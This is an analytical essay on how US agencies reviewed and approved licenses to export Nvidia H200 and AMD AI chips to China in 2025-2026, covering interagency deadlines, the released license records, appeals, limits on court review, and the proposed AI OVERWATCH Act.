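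A president still needs officials to carry out his directions. In November 2026, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop*, citing anonymous sources, that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled them. Five days later, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips, which it credited to the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the Axios account is right, the White House may have turned to the Treasury and the Council because Commerce wouldn't act.

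### The H20 licenses of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that BIS set in 2023, so it could ship the chip to China without a license. According to an Nvidia securities filing, the government told the company in April 2025 that it now needed one. On July 14, Nvidia announced that it was filing applications and that the government had assured it the licenses would be granted. Defense, State and Energy can't have reviewed those applications before the government gave that assurance.

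The licenses took more than three weeks to arrive. On August 8, the Financial Times reported that BIS had begun issuing them, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Trump then told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the revenue in return for approval and that they had settled on 15 percent. His account is unusually direct evidence that a president personally negotiated particular licenses, without an appeal from any department.

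The speed alone didn't break the rules, because BIS and the departments can finish before their deadlines. But the departments may have had little left to influence apart from the conditions. At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company hadn't yet shipped any H20s under the licenses.

### What the H200 announcement left open

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and no administration had allowed its sale to China before. Trump announced that it could be sold there and that the US government would collect 25 percent. The announcement limited sales to "approved customers" but left open which companies could buy the chip, how many they could buy and on what terms.

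Later that month, Commerce sent applications to State, Energy and Defense, according to five anonymous sources cited in a Reuters report published in The Standard. One of them, an administration official, said the review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking."

The White House adviser David Sacks promoted the administration's argument that the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from catching up with American designs. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, called large exports "a significant strategic mistake." He told Reuters he couldn't fathom how the four departments could certify that the sales were in the US national security interest.

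The rules don't require such a certification from the departments. A department that thought the sales were a mistake had to object to individual applications.

For the first few weeks after the president announced that H200 sales to China could go ahead, BIS's published policy still presumed denial of the licenses. A department such as Defense could easily have justified an objection to any application by citing that policy, until BIS changed it on January 15, 2026.

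### The terms of the January rule

BIS announced the new policy on January 13 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) and explicitly linked it to Trump's announcement. BIS would now review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if they met certain requirements, which *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The policy covers chips with processing performance below 21,000 on BIS's scale and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

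Under the volume requirement, the total computing power of the chips an exporter sends to China under a license can't exceed half that of the identical chips it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Since the chips are identical, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. It's unclear from the summary by Flanagan and colleagues whether a company with several licenses has to add them together. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.

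An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a representative sample, before export to check that they are below the technical limits. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, and BIS still presumes denial if a company wants to send them to China directly from there. A company that wants case-by-case review has to bring them into the United States first. Trump separately imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of similar chips, and Flanagan and colleagues expect it to apply when the chips arrive for testing.

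The tariff may be how the government collects its share of the sales. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government chose a tariff to avoid violating ECRA, which restricts charges for export licenses. If so, part of this arrangement is more about revenue than security, and the reviewing departments had no obvious role in deciding it.

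The customer-screening terms address the risk that a Chinese cloud company could let a military customer use its H200s over the internet. The applicant must describe how the buyer screens its customers and identify any intended remote users that are located in China or other specified countries, or have parent companies there. It must also affirm that the chips aren't for military use and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access.

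These terms restrict the exporter, but they also give the departments grounds to disagree. The buyer's screening has to be "sufficiently robust," for example, and the departments could dispute what that means, as they did with "uniquely required" in SMIC's case. If Defense persuaded the others that Tencent's screening was too weak, the application would lose case-by-case review and return to a presumption of denial. So a department could still oppose a particular H200 sale without challenging the president's decision to allow such sales.

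### State's conditions

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that Commerce had finished its analysis by early February, but State was pushing for tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. Reuters summarized the report in The Standard but couldn't immediately verify it. Chinese companies were meanwhile holding back orders until they knew whether the licenses would be granted and with what conditions.

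Lutnick largely confirmed State's involvement at a hearing on February 10, when he testified that Commerce had worked out detailed terms with State and that Nvidia had to accept them (Lahiri, 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*). Nvidia had reportedly not yet agreed to proposed conditions meant to keep the chips from China's military.

On-the-record evidence of what one department contributed to a pending chip case is rare. Lutnick was defending an unpopular policy, so he had a reason to make the review sound strict. But his testimony fits the Financial Times report, whose sources seem to have been insiders describing the same negotiation. State therefore very likely got at least some of the conditions it wanted, although the public can't see which. Neither account mentions what Defense or Energy recommended.

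Trump had already approved the sales in principle, and State used the review to influence their terms. Nvidia wanted the licenses quickly, which may have given State some leverage.

### Did the review meet its deadlines?

One application has a public filing date. Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). If BIS registered that application the same day and nothing paused the deadlines, the timetable would be as follows:

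| Date | Event | Days since registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 28 | BIS's deadline to refer the application | 9 |
| January 15 | The new review policy takes effect | 27 |
| January 27 | The departments' deadline for recommendations | 39 |
| February 3 | The Financial Times reports State's push for tougher terms | 46 |
| February 10 | Lutnick testifies that Nvidia must accept the terms | 53 |
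| March 19 | The 90-day limit | 90 |
| May 11 | Date of the BIS summary that lists approvals for Tencent | 143 |

State was apparently still negotiating a week after the thirty days ran out. It may have met the deadline by recommending approval with conditions, and then kept discussing their wording. It may also have asked for missing information, which would have extended its deadline. Nvidia probably had to supply more documents anyway, because the January rule introduced certifications that a December application couldn't have included.

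If State missed the deadline, BIS could have treated the department as having no objection and ignored its demands. But Lutnick endorsed terms that State had helped to write. So either State answered in time or Commerce chose not to apply the rule.

The 90-day limit is harder to test, and the public evidence doesn't show a breach. If BIS approved the Tencent application just before May 11, the case took about 143 days and met the limit only if at least 53 of them didn't count. The time Nvidia spent considering the proposed conditions could account for many of those days, since Part 750 excludes delays the applicant agrees to. BIS may also have approved the application much earlier than May.

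Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, gave a longer timeline, saying the review and licensing "spanned more than half a year," according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But only 154 days, or about five months, passed between Trump's announcement and the BIS summary. Rizzo may have been counting from an earlier date or including later licenses. In July, for example, Reuters reported new approvals for a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms.

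### The records released in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish normally confidential records of the applications. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network, an automated local news site, reported that the approvals covered 21 applications in a BIS summary dated May 11.

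The largest published allotments appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
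| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These add up to 572,000, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers. Seven of the nine allotments are exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS or the departments settled on a standard ceiling for each buyer and supplier. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, got the same number of AMD chips as a subsidiary of Tencent, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. If the departments had judged each buyer's needs and risks separately, the numbers would probably have varied more.

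A ceiling shares some advantages with the memory limit in Huawei's licenses. It is easy to apply, and a department worried about the total computing power in China can accept it without predicting what every buyer will do. But it doesn't address the risk that a particular buyer will help the military.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China." That figure seems to refer to approvals, because the four companies account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, or 31 percent. The records don't show what share of the shipped chips they received.

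The approved companies' presence on the Defense Department's list doesn't make the licenses unlawful. According to Flanagan and colleagues' summary, the January rule excludes military end users as defined in the EAR and companies on the Entity List and certain Treasury lists, but doesn't mention the Defense Department's list. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, noted that Defense added some of the approved companies to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. But Defense had listed Tencent in January 2025, so it must already have had a view of the company when it reviewed the application. It may have accepted the sale with conditions, failed to object in time, or objected and lost.

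The published accounts of the records don't show which. They list buyers, quantities and application status, but not committee votes or recommendations from Defense, State or Energy. A BIS spokesperson said only that the bureau's decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies."

### What happened to the other requests

BIS had not approved about 2.56 million of the requested chips by May 11. The spokesperson said Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The press accounts don't give the number of those chips in applications that BIS denied, returned, left pending or approved for a smaller quantity.

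Reduced quantities probably explain a large part of the difference. According to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), companies applied to sell 948,950 chips to Alibaba and its subsidiaries, and BIS approved 75,000, or 8 percent. Nvidia alone applied to sell 445,000 chips to Tencent, and BIS approved 75,000 of them. If these figures are right, the two buyers account for nearly half of the chips BIS didn't approve. Caixin's list isn't fully reliable, because it gives the number of chips requested for Tencent as 150,000, which is actually the number BIS approved.

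Some applications must have been pending, since BIS approved more buyers by July. Several companies could also have applied to supply the same servers to the same buyer, as suppliers may have done with Huawei. If so, the 3.4 million figure would overstate what Chinese companies planned to buy.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, inferred from the records that BIS had approved about one request in four and wasn't "approving everything they got willy nilly." BIS did approve about a quarter of the chips requested, but this doesn't establish the share of applications it approved, because it could have approved every application for a quarter of the quantity. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, thought the agency had approved licenses "with little scrutiny." The figures can't settle this disagreement, because they show that BIS limited how many chips companies could sell but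 not how carefully anyone examined the buyers.

### How many chips reached China

In May, BIS's tables listed the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped." In July, Under Secretary Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then the Chinese government was limiting sales more than the US government was. Beijing had told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in specific cases, such as for research institutions, according to Flanagan and colleagues. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent had gone ahead under Chinese import licenses. He understood each company's US allowance to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had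 to stay outside mainland China. This figure may be higher than the 75,000 in the records because of licenses issued after May, or the records may be more accurate.

Several large Chinese internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. BIS had approved far more for most of the companies the report named.

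Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chips in China, as Inquisitr noted in November. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and chips were piling up in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval.

### The approved firms with empty offices

In November, The New York Times reported that Commerce had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers, according to a summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The newspaper found that New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, which is on a US blacklist. It made similar findings about another company, Maginfra. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment.

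Both names appear in Nvidia's applications. Mast called them "fake companies" and suspected that they were fronts for smuggling. His phrase "If BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms" suggests that he wasn't sure it had. According to his committee, Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in all their applications.

The reporting on New Matrix is mainly evidence about the quality of the review. A pre-license visit should have revealed an empty office, so either nobody visited, the office looked different at the time, or officials knew it was empty and approved the company anyway. An empty office and ties to a blacklisted company don't prove that anyone smuggled chips. Approval also wouldn't necessarily contradict the January rule, because having ties to a company on the Entity List is different from being on it.

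A department can object to a suspicious assembler only if it knows enough about the company. GAO found in 2025 that reviewers outside BIS often couldn't see BIS's reports on foreign parties. If that was still true, Defense might have accepted New Matrix because BIS hadn't shared what it knew, or because neither had looked into the company.

### Approvals over other departments' objections

Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales. Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary for The Next Web, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The Next Web hadn't independently verified the report.

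The report appeared in November, so "recent months" may not include the approvals in the BIS summary of May 11. Even a complete copy of the May records might not cover the cases the sources meant. Two anonymous sources are enough to take the claim seriously, but they don't establish how many licenses were involved, which departments objected or why.

The claim also fits Bloomberg's earlier account of Kessler's control over licenses, although Bloomberg's sources had mostly accused him of delaying applications. An official with that much control could also speed up the applications the president had promised to approve.

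Overriding an objection isn't necessarily a violation. Under Part 750, it depends on what the department submitted and what BIS did next:

| What happened to the objection | Could BIS issue the license? |
|---|---|
| The department missed its deadline or gave no reasons or legal grounds | Yes, if no other department had a valid objection |
| The department objected properly, but the Operating Committee's chair approved the license | Yes, if nobody appealed within five days |
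| The department appealed, but the Advisory Committee on Export Policy voted to approve | Yes, if nobody took the case to the EARB within five days |
| The department objected properly, but BIS never sent the case to the Operating Committee | No |

In the last situation, BIS would be breaking its own regulation, and Trump's announcement wouldn't change that. He could have ordered BIS to amend the procedure, but he announced only that the sales could go ahead. BIS's January rule changed the review policy but didn't give BIS the power to skip the committee.

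Kessler may have just been telling his staff what position Commerce should take. Commerce's leaders are allowed to tell staff to support a sale that State or Defense opposes, and the instruction was legitimate if the case then went to the committee. An instruction to the committee's chair would be more troubling. Neither Clinton's order nor Part 750 explicitly forbids one, but Kim described the chair's job as neutral and independent. The public accounts of The Information's report refer only to "staff."

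The objecting departments could have appealed, but there is no public evidence that they did. If they objected to selling H200s to China at all, an appeal would have had little chance, because the final decision would have been up to Trump, who had announced the policy. A narrower objection, for instance that New Matrix was a front company, might have had a better chance, because Trump had promised sales only to approved customers.

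Commerce's statements about the released records don't resolve the question. It said its approach was "based on a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026," which added security requirements for applicants, but this explains only the standard it applied. BIS's statement about consultation among several agencies is compatible with The Information's report, since BIS could have consulted State or Defense and then approved a license they opposed.

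Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that its limited H200 shipments "were legal and authorized by BIS." The shipments could have been legal even if BIS wrongly kept an objection from the Operating Committee. Part 750 makes a license void if the applicant obtained it with a false statement, but it has no such provision for a license that BIS issued without following the dispute procedure.

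## Appeals, courts and Congress

If BIS issued an H200 license without sending Defense's valid objection to the Operating Committee, almost nobody outside the four departments could challenge the license. A company whose application BIS denies can appeal only to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, and ECRA exempts licensing from most court review. Congress can demand the records, and in early December 2026 it was close to requiring 30 days' notice before BIS licenses AI chips for China.

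### What a refused applicant can do

Under Part 750, BIS must send the applicant a notice of intent to deny within five days of deciding to deny a license, and name an official who can discuss the case. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Responding may be its best chance to save the sale, because the notice must include any changes that would make BIS reconsider. If BIS would accept half the quantity, for example, the company can agree to that.

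For a notice dated March 1, the timetable is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 21 | The applicant's time to respond ends |
| April 15 | The denial becomes final, unless BIS has told the applicant that it changed its decision |
| May 30 | The applicant's time to appeal ends |

The denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, including the 20 days allowed for a response. Reuters incorrectly implied 65 days in its account of the Huawei notices.

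The rules are less clear about the deadline to appeal. Part 750 allows 45 days from the final denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, which covers appeals, counts the 45 days from the date on the "written notice of administrative action." A denial can become final without a second notice, so read literally, Part 756 could mean counting from the first notice, and the time to appeal could run out on April 15, the day the denial took effect. Part 750 specifically covers license denials, so its later deadline presumably applies.

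The appeal goes to the Under Secretary, who can delegate it to another BIS official. The applicant has to explain in writing why the decision harms it and should change. It can ask for an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary may refuse. The Under Secretary must decide "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons, and that decision is final. The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

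The applicant also has to argue without knowing what each department said. If BIS denied a license because Defense believed the buyer supplied the Chinese navy, the notice might mention only a risk of military use. If Defense had confused the buyer with a company with a similar name, the applicant wouldn't know to point that out.

Part 756 doesn't give the other departments a role in the appeal. The Under Secretary must consider the recommendations available to BIS but isn't bound by them. If the ACEP voted three to one to deny a license that Commerce wanted to approve, and the applicant appealed, a literal reading of Part 756 would let the Under Secretary, a Commerce official, overturn the vote. That would defeat the purpose of Clinton's order, which makes the ACEP's decision final unless a department appeals. A presidential order should prevail over a BIS regulation, but neither text addresses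 the conflict.

The appeal procedure doesn't cover some decisions. A supplier can appeal the denial of a license to sell to Huawei, but it can't use the procedure to challenge the rule that presumes denial. Nor can Huawei use the procedure to challenge BIS's refusal to remove it from the Entity List. The procedure doesn't exclude revocations of individual licenses, so Intel and Qualcomm could have appealed theirs in 2024.

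Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action may appeal, so the right isn't limited to applicants. But a member of the public who thinks BIS approved a dangerous sale would struggle to show that kind of harm.

### What ECRA leaves to the courts

A company that loses a case before a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can then set aside a decision that was arbitrary or broke the required procedure, or order the agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. ECRA removes these remedies for export licensing. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the government's functions under ECRA from the relevant parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, with exceptions that concern penalties.

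An applicant therefore can't use the Act to enforce the 90-day limit, and a competitor can't use it to have a license canceled on the grounds that BIS skipped the Operating Committee. The exemption also removes the usual duty to invite public comments on new rules, so BIS didn't have to invite any before it changed the policy on the H200.

Section 4821 doesn't mention constitutional lawsuits or claims that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. A company could still try either, but it would have to show much more than that BIS had judged the facts badly. If a company sues, BIS rules let the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company, though this provision creates no right to court review.

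The exemption from judicial review covers both the substance of license decisions and the procedure for making them. There is a reasonable case for keeping judges out, because the decisions often depend on intelligence about a foreign buyer and a lawsuit could last longer than the commercial life of an AI chip. But a judge does not need intelligence expertise to check whether a decision took more than 90 days or whether a case went to a committee.

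### Who may see the records

Section 4820 of ECRA keeps license records confidential, even when someone files a freedom of information request. The Secretary of Commerce can release them after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

The chair or the senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request any information obtained under ECRA or the EAR, and Commerce must provide it. The senior minority member does not need the majority's consent. If the information was submitted confidentially, however, no committee or member may disclose it unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

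Meeks and Warren, the senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, used this right on December 22, 2025, three days after Nvidia applied to sell H200s to Tencent. According to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they asked Under Secretary Kessler for information on the H200 decision by January 12 and wanted a briefing before BIS approved any H200 license.

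The lawmakers had a strong legal basis for requesting records, but a weaker one for the rest of their letter. Section 4820 sets no deadline for an answer, so the lawmakers chose January 12 themselves. It also doesn't entitle them to a briefing or require BIS to delay a license until they get one.

Whether the right of access covers the other departments' recommendations is less certain. Meeks and Warren read it as including the evidence behind a licensing decision. The right covers "any information obtained" under the regulations, which seems broad enough to include a recommendation that Defense sends to BIS under Part 750. BIS could argue that it hasn't "obtained" internal advice. The lawmakers' reading is better, because the same section provides that nothing in it authorizes withholding information from Congress. If they are right, either party's senior member could find out which departments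 objected to an H200 license.

Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further by publishing the chip license records in November 2026. The committee said he "exercised his authorities" under ECRA, but the statute authorizes the full committee, not its chair, to publish confidential information. Mast's announcement doesn't mention a vote. The committee may have held one without publicizing it, or Commerce may have agreed to the release. If neither happened, the publication probably didn't meet ECRA's terms, though this wouldn't affect the accuracy of the figures.

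### The yearly report on listed companies

A law that Trump signed on August 19, 2025, requires Commerce to report some of this information every year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, without waiting for a request. The law was a response to lawmakers' concerns about transparency, especially over restricted companies in China and Russia, according to Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025). The first report was due by August 19, 2026, if Congress had provided the money.

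The text, the U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), requires details of each application:

- the applicant, and a brief description of the item
- the end user's name and location
- the estimated value
- the date of submission and the decision

Commerce must also report the date, place and result of end-use checks, along with overall statistics. Only the statistics are exempt from the confidentiality rule, and the law doesn't require Commerce to publish them.

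The law covers only end users that are both in an arms-embargoed country such as China and on either the Entity List or BIS's separate list of military end users. The yearly report therefore covers sales to Huawei and SMIC but probably almost none of the H200 licenses, because companies on those lists don't qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule.

The required details are also of little use for studying disputes. Commerce has to give the date of each application but not the date of the decision, so the committees can't calculate how long a case took. It doesn't have to report what each department recommended or whether the case went to the Operating Committee.

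### The AI OVERWATCH Act

ECRA requires the president to notify the same two committees before amending the EAR, but it has no general requirement to notify them before BIS issues a license. In December 2025, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, which would add that requirement for advanced AI chips. The bill would cover processors at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

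In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Representative Rich McCormick, who sponsors the bill on majority voting in the Operating Committee, was one of the two opponents. He didn't explain his vote at the meeting.

The most detailed House version is the amendment Mast offered to the annual defense bill in June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee. It would require BIS to send the two committees the application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving a sale to a Chinese company. BIS couldn't issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within those 30 days.

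A president who wanted the sale could veto the joint resolution. Congress would have 30 days to both pass the resolution and override the veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The clause on joint resolutions doesn't guarantee a quick vote. Congress can already stop a sale by passing a law, so this part of the bill mainly adds early warning and a pause.

The waiting period is longer in summer, when Congress is often away. If BIS notified the committees on July 9, it could issue the license on August 8. If it notified them a day later, it would have to wait 60 days, until September 8. But the text, apparently because of a drafting mistake, doesn't extend the period for a joint resolution, so Congress would still have only the first 30 days to block the license.

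Senator Jim Banks introduced a companion bill in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It has the same waiting period but no clause on blocking a license by joint resolution. This omission matters less than it seems, because such a resolution would have to become law to take effect.

### Certification and the automatic denials

Other parts of the June text would restrict BIS more than the joint resolution would. BIS would have to certify to Congress that approving the license wouldn't harm US national security, and that there were enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The second certification would have to include a statement that the US government has no information indicating such support.

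That would be hard to certify for Tencent or Alibaba while they are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. BIS could argue that being on the list doesn't prove a company supports the military, but it would have to make that argument to a committee that already has doubts.

The bill would have BIS prepare the certifications "in coordination with" the departments on the Operating Committee, but it doesn't define that phrase. If the departments have to agree, each one would gain a veto over chip licenses for China. If BIS only has to consult them, Commerce could certify a sale that Defense considered dangerous. The ambiguity could cause a new dispute about the departments' powers.

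| | Current rules | June 2026 House text |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at or above 21,000 on BIS's performance scale | Presumption of denial | BIS must deny the license |
| H200 | Case-by-case review under the January rule | BIS must certify the sale to Congress and wait |
| Licenses already issued for covered chips | Remain valid | End when the bill becomes law |
| New applications for covered chips | Ordinary review | Automatic denial until two weeks after the administration sends Congress an AI strategy |

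While the automatic denials were in effect, BIS would have to act within one business day of receiving an application. That would leave no time to refer the case to the other departments or to give the applicant the usual 20 days to answer a notice.

The text would also give the Operating Committee the new task of approving changes to the technical thresholds. BIS could change them only after two years had passed since the strategy, and only if a majority of the committee voted in favor. Two of the committee's four departments could therefore block a change by not supporting it.

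### Does it tie the president's hands?

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the House bill before the January vote. Roll Call reported that he endorsed a social media post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China." The administration wanted to be free to decide which chips China could have.

Mast answered that the restrictions would be similar to those on foreign sales of military equipment. He argued that the chips should be treated this way because they matter to "the future of military warfare." FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said it would apply the oversight process "used since 1976 for arms sales."

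The comparison with arms sales answers the objection to notice and joint resolutions well, since they would leave the president's veto intact. It doesn't answer the objection to the rest of the June text. Canceling existing licenses or forbidding BIS to approve a whole class of chips is much more restrictive than notifying Congress of a sale. Under those provisions, the president could no longer permit a sale of the most powerful chips by directing Commerce to change its review policy, as Trump did for the H200. Supporters who distrust the administration's judgment presumably see that limit as the point of the bill.

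Representative Darrell Issa, who voted present, said the bill would start to make Congress a regulator, and "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted lawmakers to review a sale at the beginning of the application process so that they wouldn't delay chip production. But the committees would then see the case before the departments had analyzed it or settled the conditions. The number of cases may be manageable, since BIS's summary of May 2026 listed only 21 approved applications for Nvidia and AMD chips.

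Meeks supported the bill, although he would have preferred to ban H200 sales outright. He valued the delay and the review by Congress, and expected the bill to stop sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for at least two years.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In July, Banks got the act into the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The White House still opposed the act in August, Semafor reported, while three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to include it in the final bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

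Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the act in the defense bill, along with separate measures on tracking chips and on foreign chipmaking tools. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a president who wanted to stop the chip measures would have to veto a very popular bill.

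The act had not become law by December 4, and negotiators had apparently changed it. Faisal described a version that would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The June text set no end date for its ban on the most powerful chips. The final bill had not yet been released but was due within days, so it was unclear whether the certifications and the cancellation of existing licenses had survived.

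Even the June text would leave most of the existing process in place. Once the automatic denials ended, Defense, State and Energy would still review H200 applications under the same deadlines, and disputes would go to the same committees. An applicant who was denied a license could still appeal only to the Under Secretary. Licenses for chipmaking tools would not require notice to Congress.

BIS would have to notify Congress only of licenses it planned to approve. If Kessler or another official left an application pending, the committees would not be told unless their leaders asked. The bill could also make the 90-day limit harder to meet, because Part 750 excludes only certain notices to Congress from the count. Unless BIS added this one to the exclusions, an application that cleared the departments on day 70 would exceed the limit while BIS waited for Congress.
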